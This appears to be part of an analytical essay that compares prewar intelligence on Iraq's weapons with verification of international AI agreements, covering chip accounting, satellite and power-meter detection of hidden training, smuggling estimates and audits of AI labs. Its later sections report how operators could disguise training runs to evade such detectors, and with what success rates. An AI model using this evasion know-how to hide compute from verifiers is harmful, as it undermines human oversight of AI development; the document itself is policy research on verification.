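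Where the NIE did admit to gaps, the admission could make Iraq look more dangerous. The NIE judged that the agencies were "seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts" because Iraq was so good at hiding them. The lack of evidence could also have meant that the programmes were dormant, and the committee complained that the NIE never explained this.

The CIA's public version of the NIE left out more doubts. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared the two texts and found that the public one omitted the sentence "We lack specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's WMD program." Editors had also removed phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess", which turned opinions into statements of fact. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, officials told Senate staff that they had made this change "purely for stylistic reasons", because the paper would represent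 the whole government and "we" no longer seemed appropriate.

The president's daily briefs were even shorter. The White House refused to show them to the Senate committee, but the WMD Commission read those on Iraq's weapons. The commission found that the articles had little space to explain uncertainty and that the headlines omitted it. Frequent reports on one subject also made the evidence seem to be growing, even when they all came from the same source.

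Much the same happened in Britain. RFE/RL reported Butler's finding that the government's September 2002 dossier may have given readers the impression of "fuller and firmer intelligence" than existed. Butler also thought the government should have left out its prominent claim that Iraq could deploy some banned weapons within 45 minutes.

Lost caveats probably did more damage on weapons than they would have on other subjects. Richard Kerr, the retired CIA deputy director who led a review of the agency's prewar work, told PBS in an interview that policymakers rely most on the agency for technical judgements because few of them have technical training. They gave far less attention to what the CIA wrote about the likely aftermath of an invasion, since they had their own contacts and opinions on politics. A minister who had met Iraqi exiles might dispute an assessment of how Iraqis would receive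 an army, but was unlikely to dispute one about fermentors.

### What the inspectors searched and found

From 27 November 2002 until just before the invasion, inspectors could test these beliefs inside Iraq. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of them never inspected before, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. Close to a third of the inspections concerned missiles, and slightly fewer concerned biological weapons. Inspectors also flew over the country in helicopters, and from mid-February they had reconnaissance aircraft as well.

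UNMOVIC's inspectors arrived without notice. UNMOVIC (2003) reported at the end of February that Iraq had let them in promptly in virtually all cases, and that they had seen no convincing evidence that the Iraqis knew when they were coming. The commission had heard about mobile laboratories before its work began. It looked for places where such vehicles could connect to water and power, but found no mobile plants.

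Inspectors did find banned or suspicious items. Apart from the Al Samud II missiles, they established that Iraq had declared only 131 of the Volga engines it had imported. They found 14 empty rocket warheads for chemical weapons, part of a bomblet designed for chemical or biological agent, and a litre or less of a mustard gas precursor. They also confirmed Iraq's declaration that it had reinstalled eight pieces of prohibited chemical equipment. Inspectors who could find such small items had a fair chance of noticing a production line. Leaving the missiles aside, Blix told the Council in June that his inspectors had never found evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its banned programmes, or significant quantities of prohibited items.

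UNMOVIC's inspectors had made little progress in checking Iraq's accounts of its old weapons. They had asked for private interviews with 54 scientists and held 14. Iraq had named people who took part in destroying its anthrax, but the inspectors left before they could question them.

Blix also noted that the weapons UNSCOM destroyed in the 1990s were mainly ones that Iraq had declared or that inspectors had found at declared sites. For many years, neither UN commission had found significant weapons. He said that Iraq had either destroyed them or hidden them effectively. A sceptic could fairly reply that inspectors who had found so little had not shown that they could find hidden weapons.

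### How far an empty-handed search should lower belief

Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability for calculating how much new evidence should change a belief. It can show how two reasonable people could draw very different conclusions from the same inspections. The numbers below are only illustrative, and no agency is known to have made such a calculation.

Suppose an analyst is 80 per cent sure that Iraq has hidden weapons. Inspectors search and find nothing. If there are no weapons, a search is certain to find nothing. If there are weapons, the search misses them with some probability *m*. After *n* independent searches that all find nothing, the analyst's belief should be:

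belief = (0.8 × *m*ⁿ) ÷ (0.8 × *m*ⁿ + 0.2)

The numerator is the chance that Iraq has weapons and every search misses them. The denominator is that chance plus the 20 per cent chance that Iraq has no weapons.

| Searches that find nothing | Belief if a search misses real weapons 50% of the time | Belief if it misses them 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| One | 67% | 79% |
| Two | 50% | 78% |
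| Three | 33% | 77% |

A belief of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1 in favour of weapons, and each null finding multiplies those odds by the miss rate, *m*. If the miss rate is one half, three null findings reduce the odds to 1 to 2, or a belief of 33 per cent. If it is 95 per cent, the analyst would need about 41 null findings to reach the same level.

The 95 per cent assumption is plausible if inspectors are looking for a box of bacteria or a set of blueprints, both of which Iraqi scientists hid from them for twelve years, but much less plausible for the arsenal and factories described in the NIE. A stockpile of up to 500 tonnes of chemical agent, much of it new, implies plants, trucks, guards and filled shells, and it is hard to believe that hundreds of unannounced visits would miss nearly all of it.

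If an analyst decides after each failed search that Iraq must be better at hiding weapons than he thought, his belief that it has them can become almost impossible to test. Bayes' rule can make this seem reasonable. Suppose he starts out thinking that miss rates of 50 and 95 per cent are equally likely. After three searches find nothing, his belief in the weapons should fall to about 66 per cent, but if they do exist, the higher miss rate is now 87 per cent likely. He should therefore be less sure that Iraq has weapons, but more sure that it hides them well if it does. If he remembers only the second point, he will treat every empty warehouse as proof of Iraqi skill. He can avoid this by committing to a miss rate, and giving a reason for it, before the inspectors set out.

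Real searches are not independent either, because the same teams used similar methods and faced the same security services. If all three searches would fail for the same reason, such as a hiding place that nobody has thought of, the second and third add no information and belief stays at 67 per cent. UNMOVIC's 731 inspections therefore provided far less evidence than 731 independent tests would have. Different kinds of evidence are more independent, because a soil sample, a purchase record and an interview with an engineer are unlikely to mislead for the same reason.

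The example also leaves out the inspectors' most useful work, which was testing particular claims. The IAEA found that the evidence in Iraq fitted the explanation that the aluminium tubes were for rockets. In the NIE, the agencies had named the Amiriyah Serum and Vaccine Institute as a dual-use plant for biological agent, but UNMOVIC inspected it and found no sign of weapons work. An analyst who had reached 80 per cent partly because of the tubes and Amiriyah needed to lower that estimate before counting any null findings.

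### Why few officials changed their minds

Many American analysts did not think the inspectors' results were significant. The Senate committee found that they attributed the result at Amiriyah to the inspectors' relative inexperience and Iraq's practice at deception. The CIA responded to the IAEA's findings on the tubes with reports that gave few details of those findings and suggested that Iraq was fooling the IAEA. Analysts assumed that inspectors would very often miss what they were looking for, and seem not to have considered that a factory is harder to miss than a vial.

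Jervis was puzzled that neither the American nor the British services reconsidered their estimates in the last month before the war, when Iraq was at last cooperating and the inspectors were still finding no programmes. From his study of the American side, he concluded that by the end of 2002 intelligence officers had realised that the United States would go to war whatever they wrote, and had "essentially stopped doing serious and unbiased work". He thought the same might be true of the British but called this a conjecture.

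Political leaders had even less reason to wait for the inspectors. Jervis saw no evidence that Bush or Tony Blair, the British prime minister, believed that Iraq could be disarmed while Saddam ruled it. Just before the war, Blair told the House of Commons that there had been "no fundamental change of heart or mind". Inspectors could not have verified such a change. As far as Jervis could tell from the Chilcot report, nobody had thought about how to deal with a Saddam who had given up his weapons, or tried to assure him that he would survive if he did. Jervis also thought that further inspections, however thorough, could never have shown definitively that Iraq had disarmed.

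### Whether politics shaped the analysis

The official reviews cleared politicians of distorting the intelligence. Analysts "universally asserted" to the WMD Commission that political pressure had never made them change a judgement. The Senate committee found no evidence that pressure had caused the exaggerations in the NIE, although several of its Democratic members wrote separately that the committee had not explored the question properly. Butler found "no evidence of deliberate distortion or of culpable negligence" in the British dossier, according to DW's *Report Clears Blair, Assails British Intelligence* (2004).

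The Carnegie Endowment thought that the sudden change between earlier estimates and the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence by policymakers. Rovner (2012), a specialist on relations between intelligence agencies and governments, went further and argued that pressure before the war had led the agencies to distort their estimates by starting from worst-case scenarios.

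In *Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance*, the historian Maria Ryan traces the cause back to the Gulf War, arguing that politics had dominated American intelligence on Iraq ever since. When the Cold War ended, the Pentagon needed new enemies to justify its budget. Senator Sam Nunn complained in 1990 of a "threat blank" in its plans, and Powell, then the country's senior military officer, joked the next year, "I'm running out of villains." Iraq became the new enemy, and the Pentagon planned to fight two wars at once against enemies as strong as Iraq had been in 1990, although no other hostile regional power was that strong.

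The Clinton administration kept this approach, treated Iraq as the leading "rogue state" and from the mid-1990s sought to change the regime in Baghdad. Ryan argues that in this atmosphere nobody in Washington considered that the IAEA might have dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme. Analysts focused on the little they still did not know and lost sight of how much the inspectors had destroyed. She criticises the American inquiries of 2004 and 2005 for examining the CIA while ignoring what policymakers did with its work.

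The inquiries asked analysts whether anyone had pushed them to change a conclusion. Ryan describes a climate in which nobody needed to push, because analysts and policymakers shared the same assumption. An analyst who shared it would truthfully report feeling no pressure. The analysts' denials are therefore good evidence against crude interference but are little help in judging her theory.

Other evidence also counts against a strong version of Ryan's argument. Until the mid-1990s, the agencies continued to judge that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme even though Washington was already hostile to Saddam, so the political climate alone did not change their judgement. Foreign services also believed that Iraq had banned weapons, including some in countries that opposed the war and had no Pentagon budget to defend. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the services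 exchanged reports and Curveball had misled more than one of them. Ryan calls her argument a hypothesis and accepts that documents released later may disprove it.

Richard Kerr defended Vice President Cheney against accusations that he had pressured the CIA. Kerr said Cheney asked analysts how they had reached a conclusion and how much they trusted a source, but never tried to make them say something they did not believe. However, Kerr was describing his dealings with Cheney in the 1980s and early 1990s, and he had retired a decade before the NIE.

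The best evidence that policy was leading intelligence comes from subjects the agencies got right. Jervis noted that the American and British services both judged that Saddam had minimal ties to terrorists and that Iraq would be very hard to govern after him. Neither judgement affected the leaders' decisions. The leaders evidently accepted intelligence that supported the war more readily than intelligence that did not, and they could do this without changing the intelligence itself.

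### Would better analysis have reached a different answer?

Jervis (2011) wrote in *Why Intelligence Fails* that a responsible analyst could not have judged that Iraq's programmes had ceased, given what Western governments knew at the time. He disagreed with the many critics who assume that competent analysts would have concluded that Iraq had disarmed. He thought that better work would have produced less certain judgements but not fundamentally different ones. *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, the Wall Street Journal's review of the book, also identified the agencies' certainty as the failure.

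The WMD Commission was a little more demanding. It did not expect the agencies to have got everything right, but it thought they could have come much closer to the truth and should have been "more candid" about what they did not know. Analysts who had checked the evidence properly would have discarded the aluminium tubes, Curveball's reports and the claimed truck movements, leaving Iraq's history, its unexplained discrepancies and its refusal to admit inspectors. They could then have defensibly estimated in October 2002 that Iraq probably had some old chemical weapons, while admitting that they had little idea about the rest.

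The argument is less convincing for nuclear weapons, because the State Department's analysts had the same intelligence as the other agencies and rejected the judgement that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. It is also less convincing for the last weeks before the war. By March 2003 the IAEA had found no evidence that Iraq's aluminium tubes were meant for centrifuges, and had shown that the documents about uranium from Niger were forged. A responsible analyst could then have written that Iraq had probably not restarted the programme. The agencies' failure to reassess at that point is harder to excuse than their original mistake.

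### Uncertainty as a reason for war

More modest estimates might not have prevented the invasion. The political scientists Debs and Monteiro argue that a government can rationally start a preventive war out of uncertainty, even if it does not believe that its enemy is armed.

In their model, a state can make a costly investment in nuclear weapons that pays off only later. If its rival could always detect the investment, there would be no war, because the rival's threat to attack as soon as work began would deter the state from starting. In practice, detection is imperfect and the state cannot credibly promise not to arm in secret, so its rival may prefer to attack on suspicion. War becomes more likely as information gets worse and as the expected shift in power grows relative to the losses from fighting.

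In a much simplified version, a government attacks whenever the probability that its enemy is secretly arming, multiplied by the damage it expects if the enemy succeeds, exceeds the damage it expects from a war. If it expects an armed enemy to do 100 times as much damage as a war, it will attack at any probability above 1 per cent. It will therefore attack whether three searches that found nothing have lowered its estimate to 77 per cent or to 33. If it expects only twice as much damage, it will attack above 50 per cent, so the quality of the inspections determines whether it attacks.

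Debs and Monteiro think that the attacks of September 2001 moved the Bush administration towards the former position by making it more afraid of unlikely disasters and less confident that its agencies would warn of them. They cite the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Cheney, that the United States must treat some improbable threats as if they were certain. Their theory also explains why Washington did not invade North Korea, which did have a nuclear weapons programme. North Korea's conventional weapons would have made a war there far more destructive. They add that explaining the decision to invade Iraq does not mean endorsing it.

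The argument is less accurate about the evidence. Debs and Monteiro say that the inspections of 2002 and 2003 gave ambiguous results, which is fair for chemical and biological weapons. But their theory is about nuclear weapons, and the inspectors had reported no plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Iraq could not have hidden an enrichment plant as easily as a few shells, so American leaders had less reason to fear a nuclear surprise than a chemical or biological one.

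Other scholars doubt that fear of Iraqi weapons was the real motive for the invasion. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq*, divides the literature into a "security school", which includes Jervis, Debs and Monteiro, and a "hegemony school", which holds that the administration used the weapons as a pretext to extend American dominance through war. If the hegemony school is right, no inspection result could have prevented the invasion, although an early, public one might have made it harder to justify.

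Debs and Monteiro were responding to the political scientist David Lake, who accepts much of their framework but thinks self-delusion did more to cause the war. He points out that the US government ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its programmes and failed to get the best available information about what a war would cost. In the simplified comparison, an error about the cost of war matters as much as an error about the weapons. If the war will cost ten times what a government expects, a government that would have attacked at a 1 per cent risk should attack only if the risk is at least 10 per cent.

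## How confidence forms in findings about compliance with AI agreements

Analysts misjudged Iraq even though everybody agreed on what counted as a banned weapon. Compliance with an AI agreement would be harder to judge in this respect. Most international agreements that researchers have proposed would control the specialised chips used to build advanced AI. Companies around the world own such chips legally, and a chip training a forbidden model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. The closest Iraqi parallel is dual-use equipment, such as fermentors and aluminium tubes, which investigators could judge only by finding out how Iraq used it.

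### What a finding could assert

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from the IAEA's practice of checking that a state's declarations are both correct and complete. Inspectors who visit every declared data centre can test whether the declarations are correct, but they may learn nothing about a data centre the state left off its list. In Iraq, experts found that the declared Al Samud II missile broke the range limit, but UN inspectors never knew about the intelligence service's laboratories, which Iraq never declared.

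| Finding | Proposed evidence | Nearest Iraqi case |
|---|---|---|
| A party holds a stated number of advanced chips | Production and sales records, a register of locations, counts on site | The accounts of bombs and shells |
| Its known chips did only the declared work | Inspectors, logs kept by the chips, network taps, power sensors, repeating part of the work | Tagged fermentors under UN cameras |
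| It has no hidden data centre | Satellite images, electricity data, intelligence, whistleblowers | The reported mobile laboratories |
| A model meets a safety rule | Tests of the model, audits, interviews with staff | The 150-kilometre missile limit |

The missile limit was a distance, so experts could compare a design with it directly. A rule that an AI model must be safe needs a test as a proxy for safety. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could prove that a model scores below a set level on a test, but someone would still have to show that the test addresses the danger.

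### What each method can detect

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips keep logs of their work for inspectors to analyse later. Some newer proposals include estimates of how often a method would succeed.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied whether a power meter outside the data centre operator's control could reveal AI training. When many chips train one model together, they compute, exchange results and start again about once a second. Their power use rises and falls with this cycle, whereas the power use of chips answering users' requests has no steady rhythm. In simulations, the researchers' program detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five-minute recordings, and it raised a false alarm in 1 per cent of recordings that contained no training.

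They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The most effective was to vary the amount of work in each cycle as much as possible, which hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute recordings. A full day of recording still revealed at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In small experiments, training an equally good model with the disguise also took 93 to 267 per cent more computing.

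These results are promising, but the power data did not come from a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar cycle would also set off the alarm. Disguise can weaken other methods much more. Kimpson and colleagues cite a detector that used readings from the chips to identify training with 98.2 per cent accuracy, which fell to between 43 and 87 per cent when operators disguised the hardest workloads.

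Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, inspectors who checked 1,000 innocent data centres every day would have about one false alarm a day to investigate.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites reliably reveal data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of computing power. Such sites need cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of their size. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, whose program found every site above that size and missed every one below it. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if its owner were trying to hide it. The Federation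 of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that no baseline assessment of what satellite images can show about data centres was publicly available.

A developer could also spread a training run over many small sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculated that a site with 16 H100s would draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as about 20 American households. The site would stand out if it had its own meter, because most businesses use much less power when they are closed. But it could go unnoticed behind the meter of a large factory or office, so inspectors would have to visit possible hosts at random. The table shows how many visits a year they would need to make in the United States to find at least one site within two years. The size of a training run is measured by the number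 of arithmetic operations it takes.

| Size of the secret training run | 90% chance of detection | 95% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 33,142 visits a year | 39,966 | 52,943 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 5,350 | 6,748 | 9,780 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 621 | 804 | 1,220 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites, and inspectors have to find only one. For comparison, American workplace-safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year. Parshall's main estimates assume that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips. If inspectors missed the chips half the time, they would need about twice as many visits.

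People who know about a violation might also report it. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects involve hundreds of employees, and propose that a state regularly send relevant staff to a building that the verifier controls, so that the state cannot tell which of them reported something. They suggest paying rewards only for allegations that someone else can confirm, which would discourage fabrications like Curveball's. But they say it is unclear how well such programmes would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A small group can keep a secret for years, as Rihab Taha's did.

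Baker and colleagues think states could eventually combine six largely independent methods: security features in chips, network taps, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They say nobody has yet built or stress-tested much of the technology. The methods may be less independent in practice, since network taps and power sensors are both useless at a data centre that inspectors do not know about.

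### Ten thousand missing chips

A hypothetical example shows what a small accounting error could mean. Suppose a country has imported one million H100s, and inspectors draw up a material balance like the ones for Iraq's munitions:

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Imported | 1,000,000 |
| Counted in declared data centres | 900,000 |
| Exported again, according to the country's records | 50,000 |
| Scrapped, according to the country's records | 40,000 |
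| Unexplained | 10,000 |

The account is 99 per cent complete, which is better than most of the Iraqi ones. Whether the missing 1 per cent matters depends on the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training runs above a certain size, with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Under Parshall's assumptions about the speed of an H100, 10,000 of them working together would reach 10²⁴ operations in about a day and a half, 10²⁵ in 15 days, 10²⁶ in five months and 10²⁷ in four years. The same shortfall would therefore make a finding of compliance almost worthless under the strictest proposal but weaken it only slightly under the loosest.

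Inspectors also need to know what kind of errors the records contain. Suppose clerks counted 1,000,000 chips and made independent mistakes, with a 1 per cent chance for each chip of counting one too many or one too few. Most of the mistakes would cancel out, and the typical error in the total would be the square root of 1,000,000 × 0.01, or 100 chips. A shortfall of 10,000 could not plausibly come from random mistakes, but it could come from a systematic error, such as a company never recording its broken chips, or from theft or diversion.

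The real figures are much less complete. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by Epoch AI, a research group, that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million untraced.

The same kind of gap has appeared in a company's chip holdings. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 might have been in storage or on their way to a customer, and Epoch AI's estimates included the possibility that none had gone to China. In December 2026, American prosecutors alleged that a Chinese executive working for Megaspeed had conspired to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China (PBS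 News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), the alleged scheme used replica servers to pass American inspections after the real ones had left.

If the prosecutors can prove this, the replicas are far better evidence of smuggling than the shortfall was, because bad bookkeeping could explain a shortfall but not dummy servers. An inspector who only counted boxes would have missed the replicas, while one who tests the chips inside needs to check only a small sample. If 1 per cent of the chips on a register are missing, a random check of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the missing chips (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). However, sampling from a register cannot reveal chips that nobody recorded on it.

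### Counting early and watching destruction

The IAEA could judge Iraq's nuclear programme quickly in 2003 partly because it had a baseline from the 1990s, but nobody had a baseline for Iraq's bulk biological agent.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors under an AI agreement track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, they have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. That search is harder if companies have already sold chips without a lasting record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also recommends tracking chips, because rogue data centres would be hard to detect.

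The lesson about destruction is an inference from Iraq, which spent twelve years unable to prove that it had blown up its own weapons. In the hypothetical account above, only the country's own records show that it scrapped 40,000 chips. If it secretly kept them, the true shortfall is 50,000. Inspectors could prevent this doubt by recording the serial numbers and watching a machine crush the chips. This takes little effort during the destruction but can't be done afterward. A country that wanted to be believed would have as much reason as the inspectors to insist on it.

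### Deciding in advance what would clear a suspect

American analysts never decided what evidence would persuade them that Iraq had disarmed. An AI verifier could make the same mistake when a power sensor raises an alarm and the operator offers an innocent explanation.

Baker and colleagues propose that a verifier respond to ambiguous evidence in steps. It first asks for clarification, then investigates the particular site or group of employees more intensively, and then asks for more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, it could demand that the party switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. They also suggest partial penalties, so that a party cannot build up a serious violation from many ambiguous ones.

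Another inference from the Iraqi experience is that an agreement needs rules for ending an investigation. The parties could agree, for example, that if an operator repeats a sample of the suspicious work under supervision and the power readings match the original ones, the verifier will close the case and not count the alarm against the operator later. Without such a rule, an operator with many false alarms would slowly gain a reputation for cheating. The verifier should choose the sample, so that the operator cannot easily exploit the rule.

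Six American companies will soon face a version of this problem. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of its models. The companies also promised controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". They are to have minimum internal standards for these controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

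The deadline for hiring the auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also set their own standards. A favourable audit would mean more if each company published beforehand what its auditor would test, how much access the auditor would get and which results would count as a failure. Otherwise, readers couldn't tell whether an auditor who reported no problems had found a safe company or hadn't looked very hard.

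### Publishing the chance of a miss

A search that finds nothing is informative only if it would probably have found a violation if there were one, as the calculation about Iraq's hidden weapons showed. Verifiers should therefore publish an estimate of how often they would miss a violation. Nuclear inspections provide a precedent. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites an IAEA target of about 90 per cent for detecting significant diversions of material, which implies inspectors would miss about one in ten.

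Publishing such a figure carries a risk, because a potential cheat can read it too. Parshall uses a standard model in which a rational party cheats only if its chance of being caught is below gain ÷ (gain + penalty). If the gain from cheating is nine times the penalty, inspectors need a detection rate of at least 90 per cent to deter it. A rate of 95 per cent would deter a party that stood to gain up to 19 times the penalty. Publishing a low rate might therefore invite cheating, although publishing a high enough one strengthens deterrence. But keeping a low rate secret lets other governments place too much trust in the verifier's null findings.

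Estimates of chip smuggling depend heavily on the detection rate, which nobody knows. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations that together alleged the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. To estimate the total, it had to assume what share of the smuggling had become public. If all the allegations were true, a share of 80 per cent would put the total at 375,000, and a share of 10 per cent would put it at three million.

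Epoch AI chose a median share of 25 per cent, influenced by evidence on tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gave the range as 10 to 80 per cent in the main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a note. It also discounted the allegations to allow for possible errors. It then made a second estimate from the number of sellers in China and how much each sold. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. The combined estimate was 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined estimate would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

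The two methods roughly agree, which is reassuring, although both relied partly on the same press reports. Nearly nine-tenths of the alleged diversions came from two cases, Megaspeed and a group of employees at the server maker Supermicro. Epoch AI treated these as separate, but the December indictment of Supermicro employees alleges that some of the orders were really for Megaspeed, so the original total may count some chips twice.

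Epoch AI published its assumptions, so a reader who thinks investigators catch half of all smuggling can work out a different answer. Readers of the 2002 estimate of Iraq's chemical stockpile couldn't do the same.

### The dispute over distillation

Officials in 2002 often treated what Iraq could make, what Saddam wanted and what Iraq had done as one accusation. Similar confusion could easily arise in a current dispute between the United States and China over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

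The accusation raises at least three questions. The first is whether the companies collected the outputs, which American developers can investigate in their own records of accounts and requests. The second is whether collecting them broke a rule. Distillation is a common technique and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models to build competing ones. The third, and the hardest to answer, is how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models.

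The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a finding by Republican chairmen that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures by the agencies and Anthropic do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector.

Proof that a company sent millions of requests to an American model would answer the first question but not the third. To measure the effect of the disputed data, researchers would need to train similar models with and without it and compare them, and only the Chinese companies have everything needed to do this for their own models. The agencies may well be right about the conduct. But a policymaker who concludes from real distillation that China could not progress without it would be making a leap similar to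 the one analysts made when they concluded from Iraq's real evasion of sanctions that its aluminium tubes had a nuclear purpose.

### Where the comparison with Iraq fails

Nobody could impose inspections on the United States or China the way the Security Council could on a defeated Iraq. Parshall's method relies on trustworthy electricity meters. That is reasonable for American inspectors in America, but a foreign verifier would depend on the inspected state's own meters. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise did not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

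*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judges that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special hardware in the data centres and build another one, trusted by both sides, to analyse sensitive information without revealing it. Even then, a powerful state might have little to fear from being caught. By the rule Parshall uses, a state that values success at 100 times the likely penalty will cheat unless the chance of detection is above 99 per cent.

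Verifiers would have a large advantage that the UN lacked, because the most advanced AI chips depend on a handful of companies, whereas Iraq could turn to hundreds of foreign suppliers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could establish how many chips exist. But counting chips would be only the first step, because the smuggling estimates show that companies and middlemen can divert them long after they leave the factory.

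A trained model is much harder to control than a chip. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are stored in files that anyone with access can copy. If a company deletes a forbidden model in front of inspectors, they can confirm only that one copy is gone. The nearest Iraqi equivalents are al-Ubaydi's centrifuge blueprints and Taha's box of bacteria, which inspectors never found. Limits on chips can still restrict who trains such a model or runs it on a large scale, but inspectors cannot use them to confirm that nobody has kept a copy.

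Progress in software can also make a chip limit obsolete. Iraq's centrifuges would have needed roughly the same amount of work in 2003 as in 1993, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Parshall cites an estimate that the efficiency of training methods now triples every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in just over two years. The inspections needed for a 95 per cent chance of catching the training run would rise from about 6,700 a year to 40,000. If an agreement slowed the improvement to 50 per cent a year, the rate Parshall uses for a strict regime, the same reduction in computing would take almost six years.

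Governments would have to restrict research as well as chips to slow software progress. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways of checking such restrictions, ranked by an informal assessment of their benefits and drawbacks. Inspectors would be looking for ideas, code and small experiments, which leave much less physical evidence than a data centre.
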